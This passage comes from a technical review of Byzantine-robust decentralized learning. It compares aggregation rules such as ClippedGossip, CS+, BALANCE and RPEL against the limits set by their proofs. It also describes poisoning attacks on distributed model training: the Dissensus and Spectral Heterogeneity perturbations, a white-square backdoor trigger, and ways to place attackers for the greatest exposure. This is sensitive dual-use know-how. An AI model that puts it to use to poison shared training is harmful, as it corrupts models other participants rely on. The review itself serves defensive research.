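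Their convergence theorem does not explain these results. An honest node on the torus with four honest neighbours and one Byzantine neighbour gives the Byzantine neighbour a Metropolis weight of 1/6. With γ = 0.131, Theorem I allows a Byzantine weight of only about 0.05%, roughly 300 times less. On the small-world graph, which has as many links as nodes, some node has at most two honest neighbours, so μ2 is at most 2. One Byzantine neighbour is then enough to violate even the condition 2b < μ2. ClippedGossip still trained well because these attacks were not the worst possible for these graphs.

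He and colleagues' figures for the torus are also inconsistent. They give γ as 0.131 and write that each of the nine nodes has three neighbours, which is impossible because it would require 13.5 links. In a 3 by 3 torus every node has four neighbours, and with Metropolis weights γ is 0.6 before any attackers join and at least 3/7, or about 0.43, even if both attackers attach to the same node. If the graph was a true torus, the Byzantine weight was still about 15 times the theorem's limit, rather than 300 times. With unit weights, μ2 would be 3, so one Byzantine neighbour per node would satisfy 2b < μ2 but not 4b < μ2, the condition for CS+.

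### The Dissensus attack

None of those four attacks makes use of the graph. He and colleagues therefore designed one that does, called Dissensus. The attackers around an honest node calculate the combined pull of its honest neighbours and send models that pull the other way:

x_j = x_i − ε × (Σ_k W_ik (x_k − x_i)) / (total weight of i's Byzantine neighbours)

where k runs over the honest neighbours. Suppose a node holds 4, its two honest neighbours hold 5 and 7, its one Byzantine neighbour sends v, and all four values have weight 1/4. The honest pull is (1 + 3)/4 = 1. With ε = 1, the attacker sends v = 0 and the plain average is again 4, as in the isolation attack. With ε above 1, the node moves away from its honest neighbours. Under plain gossip the attack leaves the average of the honest models unchanged, since the pulls between honest neighbours are equal and opposite, but it stops the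 nodes from agreeing.

One training experiment tested ClippedGossip on two joined cliques with eleven honest nodes and attackers placed next to the bottleneck. It used ε = 1.5 and adjusted the weights to keep γ fixed while the Byzantine weight δ_max grew. ClippedGossip's accuracy fell considerably as δ_max rose. At the highest values, the average of all the honest models did worse than the averages within each clique, so the cliques had in effect stopped communicating. When two Dissensus attackers joined a network of ten honest nodes away from the bridge, ClippedGossip was the only rule that brought the cliques to agreement despite different data. Two cliques of five joined by one bridge have a μ2 of about 0.3, far below the 2 required for a single Byzantine neighbour, so guarantees based on μ2 again do not cover this result.

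He and colleagues also tested their ring of five honest nodes without the third Byzantine neighbour at one of them, so that every honest node had two Byzantine neighbours. The trimmed mean and the geometric median sometimes withstood the attacks on this ring, but always failed when the third neighbour was present. ClippedGossip withstood the attacks in both cases. However, the honest nodes all had the same data distribution and the clipping radius was only 0.1, so a node that almost ignored its neighbours could still have learned well.

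### Consensus error against δ_max/γ²

To check how the error depends on the graph, He and colleagues simulated pure averaging with four honest nodes. Two started at 0 and two at 200, so the correct average was 100 and the initial mean squared error was 10,000. Two Byzantine nodes used the Dissensus attack with ε = 0.05. By changing the link weights, they tested Byzantine weights from 0.05 to 0.5 on honest subgraphs with many values of γ.

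The median and the trimmed mean had large errors even with small Byzantine weights. For ClippedGossip, the squared error after the last round rose almost in proportion to δ_max/γ², which predicted it better than δ_max or 1/γ² alone. He et al. think this confirms their theory.

The simulations are weaker evidence than they appear. The largest γ that He and colleagues tested was about 0.03, so even with a Byzantine weight of 0.05 the ratio δ_max/γ² was about 54. Theorem I guarantees an improvement only when this ratio is below 1/32, so every point on the plot is at least 1,700 times over the limit. The runs also used the clipping radius from the proof, which no real node could calculate. Because the error was not plotted against δ_max/γ, the results do not show whether it depends on γ quadratically or linearly, and this dependence is what later proofs improved.

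### Spectral Heterogeneity

Gaucher and colleagues derived Dissensus from the more general question of which small push on each honest node would make the honest nodes disagree most. If the attackers want to maximize disagreement after the next round, measured over all links, the best push is away from each node's honest neighbours, which is Dissensus. But gossip quickly removes most kinds of disagreement, so much of this push has little lasting effect over many rounds.

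Their own attack, Spectral Heterogeneity, targets the disagreement that lasts longest. After many rounds of gossip, almost all of the remaining disagreement follows the slowest-decaying pattern, the eigenvector of μ2. The signs of its entries divide the graph into two parts with few links between them. The attackers measure how far the honest models already differ along this pattern and push the two parts further apart. On two joined cliques, they push one clique up and the other down. Dissensus pushes in the same directions if the cliques already agree internally. Otherwise the two attacks differ, because Dissensus also acts to preserve differences within cliques that the next few rounds would remove anyway.

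The size of the push matters as much as its direction. If the push is too large, a rule that discards outliers will discard it, and training then proceeds as if nobody had attacked. Gaucher and colleagues point out that such attacks can make trimming rules look much safer than they are. Their simulated attackers therefore search, for each honest node in each round, for the push that moves the rule's output furthest from the true sum over the honest neighbours.

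### Two cliques of 13

The main tests used two cliques of 13 honest nodes, with eight links from each node to the other clique, so that μ2 = 16. Each honest node had b Byzantine neighbours, with b ranging from 1 to 11. Gaucher and colleagues compared CS+, the geometric trimmed sum, IOS and a version of ClippedGossip. That version sets each node's clipping radius by applying the formula from He and colleagues' proof to the node's h closest neighbours, where h is its number of honest neighbours. The radius is usually larger than under the adaptive rule He and colleagues recommend, but no theorem covers either rule.

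In the averaging task, each node held a vector with five coordinates. The first coordinate was near 5 in one clique and near −5 in the other, so almost all the initial disagreement lay across the weakest cut. Each run lasted 100 rounds and was repeated with six random seeds. In the training task, the nodes trained a small network on MNIST for 300 rounds with a single seed. Each node's mix of digits was drawn at random, regardless of its clique, so there was no systematic disagreement between the two cliques until the attackers created it. The averaging task is therefore a harder test of the bottleneck.

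The table gives the limits predicted by the proofs for these cliques and for the random graphs of 20 honest nodes that Gaucher and colleagues also tested.

| Rule | Most Byzantine neighbours covered, two cliques of 13 | μ2 needed on the random graphs if b = 3 | μ2 needed if b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rule | 7 | above 6 | above 8 |
| CS+ | 3 | above 12 | above 16 |
| Geometric trimmed sum | 1 | above 24 | above 32 |
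| ClippedGossip, radius from the proof | 1 | above 24 | above 32 |
| IOS | 0 | at least 107 | at least 143 |

In the training runs on the two cliques, the Spectral Heterogeneity attack damaged ClippedGossip, the trimmed sum and IOS more than Dissensus or "a little is enough" did. CS+ was highly resilient to all three attacks. Gaucher and colleagues conclude that their theory correctly ranks the existing methods' breakdown points, and that some rules, such as the one equivalent to the trimmed sum, fail before the limit that no rule can exceed.

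The ranking supports the theory better than the exact thresholds do. The thresholds guarantee an improvement after one round, but the averaging task measured the error after 100 rounds. For CS+ with b = 1 on this graph, the bound on how far the honest average can drift over many rounds is about twice the initial squared error. The theory therefore gives no guarantee on the error after 100 rounds for any value of b in the experiment.

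CS+ can also fail within the tested range of b. Once each clique agrees internally, the attack that freezes CS+ on two cliques with fewer than 2b cross links per node works on this graph if b is 5 or more. CS+ therefore withstood the attacks that Gaucher and colleagues ran in training, but it would not withstand every attack on this graph.

A smaller CIFAR-10 experiment used two cliques of eight nodes, with six cross links per node and μ2 = 12. The paper lists b = 1 in the text but b = 3 in the table of settings. The one-round guarantees cover both CS+ and the trimmed sum if b = 1, but neither if b = 3, since CS+ requires 4b < 12. Gaucher and colleagues report that the attacks' effect on training loss did not always carry over to test accuracy, especially for Spectral Heterogeneity and Dissensus.

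### Random graphs with a fixed number of attackers

In the random-graph experiments, Gaucher and colleagues fixed the Byzantine weight and varied the connectivity by linking each pair of 20 honest nodes with a probability between about 0.25 and 1. They plotted the final error against the μ2 of the resulting graph. They used the same four rules, with six seeds for averaging and one for MNIST.

The number of Byzantine neighbours per honest node, b, is uncertain here too. The experiment's description and both plot captions give 4, but the settings table gives 3. Since the description and captions agree, 4 is more likely. The value affects which results count as surprising. With b = 4, no rule can have a general guarantee unless μ2 is above 8, and CS+ needs μ2 above 16. With b = 3, these thresholds are 6 and 12.

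The proofs cover only dense graphs, if any. The largest possible μ2 for 20 honest nodes is 20, on the complete graph, which is too low for the proofs for the trimmed sum, ClippedGossip and IOS to cover any graph in this experiment. For CS+, an incomplete graph qualifies only if every node is linked to at least 17 of the 19 others when b = 4, or at least 13 when b = 3. Good results on the sparser graphs would be evidence that CS+ does better in practice than its proof guarantees, but they could not confirm its threshold for sparse graphs, because no sparse graph of this size meets it.

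### BALANCE and other graphs

After He and colleagues' work and before Gaucher and colleagues', other researchers proposed rules that filter models by their distance from the node's own. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via Remove-then-Clip Aggregation* (Yang and Ghaderi, 2024) proposed that each node discard some of its neighbours' models and clip the rest, and reported better results than with existing rules. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed BALANCE, which ignores a neighbour's model if it is too far from the node's own.

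In BALANCE, node i accepts node j's model only if the distance between the two models is at most a certain fraction of the norm of node i's own model. This fraction shrinks during training, from 0.3 to about 0.11 in the experiments. Node i then averages the accepted models and takes the midpoint between that average and its own model. It does not need to know how many of its neighbours are Byzantine.

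BALANCE's convergence theorem requires only that the honest subgraph be connected and sets no limit on the Byzantine weight. The impossibility results would rule out a strong guarantee under these conditions, and this one is weak. With the settings of the MNIST experiments, its error floor is 2,000 × G × M, where G and M are upper bounds on the norms of the gradient and the model. The squared gradient norm can never exceed G², so the theorem is informative only if G is more than 2,000 times M. The theorem also assumes that all nodes draw their data from the same distribution, in which case each could learn without the others.

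The main experiments had 20 nodes, four of them malicious. Every node had ten neighbours, and about 80% of its MNIST training data came from a single class. Fang and colleagues averaged ten repetitions and reported the highest test error among the honest nodes, because a low average can hide a few models with high error. Nodes that trained alone had an error of up to 29%. The full version of *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* adds results for other graphs. The table shows the highest error, in per cent, under an attack designed to defeat trimming.

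| Rule | Complete graph | Ten neighbours each | Random graph | Small-world graph | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 91 | 91 | 87 | 91 | 91 |
| Trimmed mean | 88 | 81 | 42 | 87 | 90 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 88 | 63 | 65 | 87 | 90 |
| ClippedGossip | 91 | 91 | 89 | 91 | 90 |
| UBAR | 17 | 14 | 23 | 14 | 13 |
| BALANCE | 10 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 10 |

BALANCE's error stayed at 12% or below on every graph under all seven attacks in this comparison. UBAR did well in the comparison, but its error reached 90% or more on every graph when the malicious nodes trained on random noise. Under the Dissensus attack on the ten-neighbour graph, the errors were 91% for ClippedGossip, 86% for the trimmed mean, 23% for UBAR and 10% for BALANCE.

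The trimmed mean did much better on the random graph than on the complete one, so connectivity alone does not explain the results. Its error follows more closely the share of links that join a Byzantine node to an honest one. Fang and colleagues generated three random graphs in which this share was 16%, 22% and 32%, and the trimmed mean's error was 39%, 55% and 87%. On the complete graph the share is 34% and the error was 88%. This agrees with the view that the weight of Byzantine links matters more than the number of Byzantine nodes, which was four every time. However, Fang and colleagues did not hold μ2 constant across these graphs, so the experiment does not separate the effect of connectivity from that of the Byzantine links.

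ClippedGossip's failure even on the complete graph conflicts with the results of He and colleagues. One possible reason is that Fang and colleagues describe the rule differently. In their version, a node shortens a neighbour's model until it is no longer than the node's own, whereas He and colleagues shorten the difference between the two models. Under Fang and colleagues' version, an attacker can send a node the negative of its own model without being clipped, because the two have the same length. If the code follows this description, these figures are weak evidence about ClippedGossip itself.

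BALANCE did as well on the ring as on the complete graph, which shows how easy the task is. Each node in the ring has only two neighbours, and the four malicious nodes split the honest nodes into separate groups unless all four sit side by side. Fang and colleagues also report that BALANCE withstood their strongest attack when 16 of the 20 nodes were malicious, leaving each honest node with at most three honest neighbours out of ten. They assigned data to nodes at random, so no graph had a bottleneck between two groups of nodes with different data. Because BALANCE rejects models far from a node's own, the two cliques with different digits that He and colleagues used would be a more revealing test.

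### Small networks, small images and few repetitions

The networks in these experiments had between 6 and 50 nodes, including the Byzantine ones. The largest simulation of this kind discussed so far, by Zhang, Qian and colleagues, had 150 nodes, but each had about 75 neighbours. Graphs of these sizes can hardly be sparse and also satisfy the theorems. For example, on the two cliques of 13, where CS+ has a one-round guarantee for up to three Byzantine neighbours, each honest node is linked to 20 of the 25 others. In a well-mixed network of thousands of nodes, 11 honest neighbours per node would be enough for the CS+ guarantee to hold with one Byzantine neighbour, but none of these experiments used such a network. The experiments also cannot test predictions about what happens as networks grow, such as the factor √N in the guarantee for IOS.

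He and colleagues ran each training experiment once, as did Gaucher and colleagues, so a small gap between two rules may be due to chance. Large failures, such as accuracy stuck at 50%, are much less likely to be due to chance and have a clear mechanism. Most of the data are small images of digits, clothes or everyday objects. Later experiments have often been at the same scale or smaller. *Adaptive Decentralized Federated Learning for Robust Optimization* (2025), for example, compares its method with BRIDGE and ClippedGossip on synthetic data and random graphs.

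None of these papers reports a test on a physical network. The closest is an experiment by Fang and colleagues that used motion data from the smartphones of 30 people, each of whom served as one node. The network was simulated on four graphics processors, and every node had 15 neighbours.

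## Experiments on where the Byzantine nodes sit

On a complete graph it makes no difference which nodes are Byzantine, because every node is linked to all the others. On a sparse graph, their positions affect both the Byzantine weight b and the honest subgraph's μ2. If two adjacent nodes in a ring of six are Byzantine, the four honest nodes form a line and μ2 is about 0.59. If the two Byzantine nodes are opposite each other, they split the honest nodes into two pairs and μ2 is zero. Both placements give b = 1. On the 10 by 10 torus, b does change with position: four Byzantine nodes in a square block give b = 1, while four placed around a single honest node give b = 4.

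The theorems allow for this, but an experiment has to use particular positions, and its result may depend on them.

### How published tests place the attackers

In *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026), Gabrielli and Tolomei compared the placements in seven papers on attacks and defences and found no common convention. UBAR's developers added Byzantine nodes at random to random graphs. A paper on selfish participants used the last-numbered nodes. Fang and colleagues fixed the malicious nodes in each graph when they tested BALANCE, without a rule based on the graph. In their small-world and torus runs, He and colleagues built the honest network first, then attached extra Byzantine nodes to randomly chosen honest ones. Attackers added this way cannot disconnect the honest nodes, but attackers who take over existing nodes can.

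Gabrielli and Tolomei classify Gaucher and colleagues' placements of Byzantine nodes as ad hoc. That is a little harsh, because those experiments gave every honest node the same number of Byzantine neighbours. This sets b directly, as a test of a theorem about b requires.

### What the exposure score measures

Gabrielli and Tolomei propose a score for how strongly a given set of Byzantine nodes can influence the honest ones. Let W be the matrix of mixing weights. The entry of W^t for nodes i and k is the weight with which node k's value reaches node i after exactly t rounds, added up over all routes through the network. The score, which they call Byzantine Placement Influence, is

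(1 / number of honest nodes) × Σ_t Σ_i Σ_k (W^t)_ik

where t runs over the training rounds, i over the honest nodes and k over the Byzantine ones. It is the average honest node's total exposure during training. If every Byzantine node adds the same fixed vector to its model in every round, and the honest nodes use plain averaging, the score is proportional to how far the attack moves the average honest node, leaving aside the effect of the gradient steps.

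In the ring of six, all the weights are 1/3. Two adjacent Byzantine nodes each reach one honest neighbour in the first round, so the average exposure of the honest nodes is 1/6. It rises to 2/9 in the second round because some of the influence has travelled one link further. Two opposite Byzantine nodes give every honest node an exposure of 1/3 in both rounds. Over two rounds, the scores are 0.39 for the adjacent pair and 0.67 for the opposite pair.

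Any two nodes in a complete graph of six also score 0.67. On every connected graph, the entries of W^t approach 1/n as t grows, so each late round adds about m/n to the score, where m is the number of Byzantine nodes. The position of the Byzantine nodes determines only how soon the exposure reaches that rate. With five Byzantine nodes among 50, every placement on a complete graph scores exactly 3 over 30 rounds. Because the weights are symmetric, no placement on any other graph can score above 3.05. A sparse graph therefore does not raise this kind of exposure much, but it does make some placements less effective for the attackers.

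The score leaves out the harm attackers do by cutting honest nodes off from one another. The opposite pair on the ring scores the same as any pair on the complete graph, although μ2 is 0 in the first case and 4 in the second. The score also assumes a fixed network whose layout the attackers know, and it assumes plain averaging, whereas under a robust rule the effective weights would change with every message.

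### Five attackers on six sparse graphs

Gabrielli and Tolomei tested the score on networks of 50 nodes, five of them Byzantine, which trained a small neural network on MNIST for 30 rounds. All nodes drew their data from the same distribution and used plain averaging with Metropolis weights. Average degree was between about four and five on each of the six kinds of graph:

- The ring of cliques consists of ten cliques of five nodes, with a single link from each clique to the next.
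- The dragonfly graph has the same ten cliques, but each has links to four others.
- The scale-free graph has a few hubs with many neighbours.
- The community graph has five loosely connected groups of ten nodes.
- The core-periphery graph has ten well-connected nodes and 40 with few links.
- The geometric graph links nodes that are close together on a plane.

In the main attack, the Byzantine nodes all added a large vector in the same random direction to their models. In the second attack, a backdoor, they trained on some images with a white square in the corner and the label 0, so that other nodes' models would also learn to read any image with the square as a 0.

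The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the honest nodes lost in the main attack under four ways of choosing the five Byzantine nodes. The last two columns give the percentage of marked images on which the backdoor worked. "Highest exposure" is the highest-scoring placement that an approximate search found.

| Graph | Random | Most neighbours | Far apart | Highest exposure | Backdoor, random | Backdoor, highest exposure |
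|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core-periphery | 13.1 | 19.3 | 17.1 | 20.8 | 17.0 | 60.6 |
| Scale-free | 14.1 | 19.6 | 17.1 | 20.5 | 19.7 | 59.5 |
| Geometric | 15.2 | 15.3 | 18.4 | 20.6 | 32.3 | 48.9 |
| Communities | 16.1 | 20.6 | 16.5 | 21.3 | 27.2 | 64.7 |
| Ring of cliques | 18.2 | 18.4 | 20.9 | 21.2 | 38.6 | 44.0 |
| Dragonfly | 19.8 | 19.9 | 20.7 | 20.8 | 41.4 | 45.3 |

Position mattered most on the core-periphery graph, where the loss rose from 13.1 points to 20.8. Core nodes there average about 11 neighbours and peripheral nodes fewer than three. Five random nodes include only one core node on average. On the ring of cliques, all nodes have similar numbers of neighbours, and the loss rose only from 18.2 to 21.2.

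The highest-exposure placements caused losses of between 20.5 and 21.3 points on all six graphs, which is consistent with the ceiling on the score. The graphs differed mainly in how much smaller the loss was under a random placement. The experiments did not include a complete graph, which would have been a useful reference.

Each figure averages five runs, and the random column uses five random placements per graph. The one-point gap on the dragonfly graph is within the margin of error, while the gap on the core-periphery graph is far outside it. Position had a larger effect on the backdoor than on the main attack because a backdoor fades within a few links of its source, while the loss in the main attack spreads further.

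### Central nodes or well-separated ones

Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023) had earlier tried simpler ways of choosing strong positions. In *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, they placed three attackers in a network of 60 nodes, either at random or at nodes that ranked highly on measures such as degree. When the honest models had reached 90 to 93% accuracy, backdoors from central nodes were generally about twice as successful as those from random ones. At 97% accuracy, the attack was highly successful from any position. These results are consistent with position affecting how soon the attackers' influence spreads but not how large it eventually becomes.

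Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, compared central attackers with attackers far from one another. They trained 25 nodes, five of them malicious, on images of clothing. The malicious nodes trained on distorted images, and the honest ones used an averaging method with no defence. On geometric graphs, the honest nodes' final accuracy was 20.6% with well-separated attackers, 21.4% with randomly placed ones and 34.3% with central ones. Central attackers did the least damage there because central nodes in a geometric graph tend to be close together and influence the same neighbours. On random graphs, position made little difference. On sparse preferential-attachment graphs, which have hubs, central attackers did the most damage, and the honest nodes' final accuracy was 19.3%, against 21.1% with randomly placed attackers.

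Gabrielli and Tolomei found the same difference between graph types. Placing Byzantine nodes where they had many neighbours worked well on the scale-free graph but no better than random placement on the geometric one, where spacing them apart worked better. The exposure score does well on both graphs because it accounts for reach and overlap.

Attackers can also lose the advantage of a good position if the network changes. When Piaseczny and colleagues removed nodes and links at random after choosing the attackers, the advantage of well-separated attackers on geometric graphs shrank as failures became more common. On preferential-attachment graphs, randomly placed attackers did the most damage at all but the lowest failure rates.

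### Placement against robust rules

The experiments described so far used plain averaging, which is not designed to resist Byzantine nodes. Bhattacharya, Helo and Siegel (2024), in *Impact of Network Topology on Byzantine Resilience in Decentralized Federated Learning*, tested Krum and the geometric median on 128 nodes, with attackers that sent random noise. On a scale-free graph, accuracy was about 87% when a random 30% of the nodes were Byzantine, compared with at least 95% without attackers. When the Byzantine nodes were instead the 25% with the most neighbours, accuracy fell to 5% with Krum and 15% with the geometric median. When they were only the 15% with the most neighbours, both rules still reached 89%.

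Counting links instead of nodes helps explain the collapse. In a large preferential-attachment network, the best-connected fraction q of the nodes holds about √q of all link ends. By this estimate, the top 25% make up about half of a typical node's neighbours, and the top 15% about 39%. Both rules lose their guarantees when half of their inputs are Byzantine. The best-connected attackers, though fewer, thus made up a larger share of most neighbourhoods than the 30% placed at random.

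Gabrielli and Tolomei reran BALANCE on two of the graphs that Fang and colleagues had used, with 20 nodes and four attackers. They kept everything the same except the attackers' positions:

| Graph | Backdoor success, original positions | Backdoor success, highest-exposure positions |
|---|---|---|
| Random graph | 39.2% | 99.8% |
| Ring | 16.0% | 82.4% |

BALANCE sometimes did worse than plain averaging against the backdoor attack. A backdoored model can be close enough to an honest one to pass a distance test, and if the test also rejects some honest neighbours, the malicious ones get more weight. In a longer run with the main attack, Byzantine nodes in the original positions again did little damage, while those in the highest-exposure positions caused an accuracy gap that grew throughout training.

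These figures are good evidence about the effect of position but weaker evidence about BALANCE. Fang and colleagues reported backdoor success of only 1% on both graphs, but the rerun used different settings. In BALANCE, a node rejects a neighbour's model if its distance from the node's own model exceeds a set fraction of the length of the node's own model. That limit started at 0.3 in their tests and at 1.5 in the rerun. Nodes in the rerun also gave their neighbours' models three quarters of the weight instead of half. With a limit above 1, a node accepts even a model whose parameters are all zero, and the limit stayed above 1 for the first 80% of training. A stricter limit might have stopped the backdoor, but nodes would also have rejected more honest models. The rerun does not show how BALANCE would perform with its original settings against well-placed attackers.

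A rule may therefore look robust only because its attackers were placed where they could do little damage. Defence papers usually report the number of Byzantine nodes, which gives little information about placement. The number of Byzantine neighbours of the most exposed honest node, and whether the honest nodes remained connected, are more informative. Repeating a test with several random placements may not help if the damaging ones are rare. On the core-periphery graph, for example, five random nodes are all in the core only about once in 8,400 draws. Random placement is still the right test if the Byzantine nodes are faulty machines that fail independently of their position.

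### Are sparsity and robustness opposed?

Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso argued in *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?* (2023) that robustness and sparsity are "in direct opposition". In federated learning, where a central server averages everyone's models, each of n users has 1/n of the influence, provided the server is honest and limits the size of each contribution. In gossip learning, a node with d neighbours gives each of them about 1/d of the influence over its model. A sparse network keeps d small to reduce communication, so each Byzantine neighbour has more influence. The paper concluded that it may be impossible to have both robustness and low communication.

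Their test had eight honest nodes and one Byzantine node, which knew every message and used the Dissensus attack against plain averaging. They linked the honest nodes in a ring, then gave each more neighbours, and finally linked them all, while the attacker kept the same number of neighbours. The honest models disagreed most on the ring and least on the complete graph. *DART* (2024) also reports that fully connected networks resist untargeted poisoning better than rings and stars, and attributes this to dilution. Adding honest links both lowers the Byzantine weight and raises μ2, so the test cannot separate their effects. The matched cliques show that a high degree alone is not enough for robustness.

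Raynal and colleagues also attacked ClippedGossip. One Byzantine node cancelled out the models that each victim received from its other neighbours and replaced them with a model of its choice. On a nine-node torus, all the honest nodes ended with 9.8% accuracy, no better than guessing, compared with at least 84% without an attack. They write that their set-up met the assumptions of ClippedGossip, but its averaging theorem requires a Byzantine weight below 1/32, and here the weight was at least 1/5. The attack therefore doesn't contradict the proof. The honest subgraph also has μ2 = 2 and b = 1, exactly at the limit where no guarantee based only on these two numbers is possible.

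The claim that gossip is always less robust than federated learning depends heavily on the honest server. Without one, and without secure broadcast, a Byzantine node can send different models to different neighbors even on a complete graph, and Raynal and colleagues showed in a small test that this lowers accuracy. In *On the Conflict of Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, Raynal and Troncoso (2024) later argued more broadly that, whether or not the network is sparse, a user can reliably reject harmful models only if it already knows roughly what a good model looks like, and that such a user has little to gain from collaborating.

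The 1/d figure applies to one neighbour in one round. Over many rounds of average-preserving gossip, a Byzantine node on a sparse graph influences a few nodes strongly and the rest more weakly, and the total exposure score is about the same as on a complete graph. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* reaches a similar conclusion about plain averaging when the poisoned nodes follow the protocol. Neither result covers an attacker that tailors its messages to each victim, as in the attack on ClippedGossip.

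Against such attackers, the outcome depends on whether they can choose their positions. If no honest node has more than one Byzantine neighbour, about 11 honest neighbours per node are enough for CS+'s guarantee in a well-mixed network of any size. But if ten attackers can sit anywhere, all ten may be neighbours of the same honest node, so b = 10 and CS+ needs μ2 above 40. Unless the honest subgraph is complete, every honest node then needs more than 40 honest neighbours, and so more than 50 neighbours in total. If the attackers are a fixed share of the network, the required degree grows in proportion to the network's size, and the opposition that Raynal and colleagues describe holds for this guarantee. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* traces the problem to the fixed graph, on which attackers can choose positions in advance, and proposes that nodes pick new neighbours at random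 in every round.

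## Neighbours redrawn each round: probabilistic guarantees and simulations

If every node contacts a few randomly chosen peers in each round, Byzantine nodes gain nothing from holding a particular position in the network, and a bottleneck between two groups disappears when the nodes draw again. But a node will sometimes draw too many Byzantine peers by chance, so robustness depends on how often that happens.

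### Pulling models instead of accepting them

In 2023, De Vos and colleagues proposed Epidemic Learning, a form of gossip training with random contacts and no defence against Byzantine nodes. In their algorithm, as described in *Dynamic Topology Optimization for Non-IID Data in Decentralized Learning* (2026), each node takes a gradient step, sends its model to k random nodes and averages the models it receives.

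When nodes push their models to one another, Byzantine nodes can send theirs to every honest node. Suppose 100 of 1,000 nodes are Byzantine and each honest node pushes its model to 15 others. An honest node then receives about 13.5 honest models per round. Byzantine nodes don't have to stop at 15 recipients, so each honest node can also receive 100 Byzantine models, more than seven times as many.

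In RPEL (Robust Pull-based Epidemic Learning), the method in *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning*, nodes pull models from their peers instead of pushing their own. In each round, an honest node requests models from s random peers and applies a robust rule to the s + 1 models it then has, including its own. It ignores any model it did not request. In the same network with s = 15, it therefore uses 1.5 Byzantine models on average, however many messages the attackers send.

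A robust rule needs a limit on the number of bad inputs, not just their average. RPEL therefore uses an upper bound b̂ on the number of Byzantine nodes in an honest node's draw, which with high probability holds for every honest node in every round of training. The effective adversarial fraction, b̂/(s + 1), must stay below one half. It is always higher than the Byzantine share of the whole network because it describes the worst draw.

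### The chance of a bad draw

In the example, a node draws 15 peers from the 999 others, 100 of them Byzantine. The chance that exactly k are Byzantine is

P(k) = C(100, k) × C(899, 15 − k) / C(999, 15)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Eight Byzantine peers are a majority of the 15, and half of the 16 models once the node counts its own. P(8) is about 0.000025, and adding the chances of nine or more gives 0.000027, or about one draw in 36,000.

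Over 200 rounds, however, 900 honest nodes make 180,000 draws. The expected number of Byzantine majorities is about 4.9, and the chance of a run without any is below 1%. Pulling from more peers quickly makes such majorities rare. The table gives the expected number of draws with a Byzantine majority over 200 rounds when 10% of the nodes are Byzantine.

| Peers pulled (s) | Byzantine peers that make a draw bad | Chance per draw, 1,000 nodes | Bad draws expected, 1,000 nodes | Bad draws expected, 100,000 nodes |
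|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8 | 1 in 36,000 | 4.9 | 600 |
| 20 | 11 | 1 in 2.1 million | 0.08 | 13 |
| 24 | 13 | 1 in 21 million | 0.008 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 16 | 1 in 690 million | 0.0003 | 0.07 |

Adding a sixteenth peer cuts the 4.9 to 0.8, because the node then holds 17 models and eight Byzantine models are no longer half of them. In general, the chance of a bad draw shrinks exponentially as s grows, while the number of draws grows in proportion to the number of nodes and rounds. With 10% Byzantine nodes, a network with ten times as many nodes therefore needs only four or five more peers per node. With 20%, it needs about ten more.

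Redrawing neighbours each round gives honest nodes more chances to draw too many Byzantine ones. On a fixed random graph with 15 neighbours per node and randomly placed attackers, only about one network in 40 would contain an honest node with eight or more Byzantine neighbours. However, that node would keep them throughout training, and attackers who choose their positions can create such nodes at will. Under RPEL, a node with a bad draw gets new peers in the next round.

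### Messages and the convergence theorem

Because s needs to grow only with the logarithm of n, the nodes send on the order of n log n messages per round, compared with n² when every node contacts every other. With 100,000 nodes and s = 30, they exchange three million models per round instead of ten billion. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* simulated the draws for this network with 10,000 Byzantine nodes over 200 rounds, and sampling 30 peers gave every node an honest majority in every round. By the calculation above, about one run in 15 would still include a bad draw. The simulation only counted the Byzantine peers in each draw, and no one trained a model at this scale.

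The proved formula for s is far more conservative. With 10% of nodes Byzantine and a 99% chance of success over 200 rounds, it requires 545 peers for 1,000 nodes and 683 for 100,000. The requirement grows slowly, but a 1,000-node network with 545 peers per node is hardly sparse. The paper acknowledges that its theoretical conditions can require a very large s, and recommends simulating the draws and picking the smallest s that keeps the effective adversarial fraction below a chosen limit.

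If no draw exceeds b̂, the bound on the average squared gradient after T rounds is, up to constants,

√((b̂ + 1)σ² / ((s + 1)T)) + ((b̂ + 1)/(s + 1)) ζ²

The second term is the error floor. Unlike the floor for ClippedGossip, it doesn't depend on the spectral gap, since every round mixes the whole network. It remains above zero even without attackers, at ζ²/(s + 1), but this is probably a weakness of the proof. Sampling errors are equally likely to push the average in either direction, so they should cancel out when learning rates are small.

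The theorem also requires much more than an honest majority. Let κ be the largest possible ratio of the robust rule's squared error to the variance of the honest inputs. The proof guarantees convergence if κ + 1/(s + 1 − b̂) is below 1/6. Suppose b̂ of the s + 1 models equal 1 and the rest equal 0. If the ones are Byzantine, all the honest models are 0, so the rule has to return 0. If the ones are honest and b̂ of the zeros are Byzantine, the inputs are the same, so the rule still returns 0, although the honest average is higher. So κ is at least b̂/(s + 1 − 2b̂) for any rule, which is below 1/6 only if b̂ is less than one eighth of s + 1.

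In the 1,000-node example, Byzantine peers make up a tenth of an average draw. To keep their share below one eighth in all 180,000 draws, each node would have to pull from most of the network. The table therefore shows the settings in which a robust rule can work at all, and the convergence theorem covers far fewer settings.

### RPEL in training

The training experiments all fell outside the theorem's condition. One MNIST network had 100 nodes, ten of them Byzantine, and each honest node pulled from 15 peers per round for 200 rounds. Simulated draws gave b̂ = 7, an effective adversarial fraction of 7/16, or 0.44. Another network had 30 nodes, six of them Byzantine, and an effective fraction of 0.375. Each node averaged every model it received with that model's nearest neighbours, then took a trimmed mean. The attackers could see the honest models a node had received before choosing what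 to send it. RPEL reached very high accuracy under the sign-flipping, inner product manipulation and "a little is enough" attacks.

The main test used CIFAR-10 and 20 nodes, three of them Byzantine, over 2,000 rounds. With six peers per round, some honest node was almost certain to draw all three attackers at some point, so the effective Byzantine fraction was 3/7, or 0.43. Accuracy still came close to 75%, and pulling from all 19 other nodes did no better. The nodes' data differed only mildly in this test, but RPEL also performed well in further tests where the data differed more.

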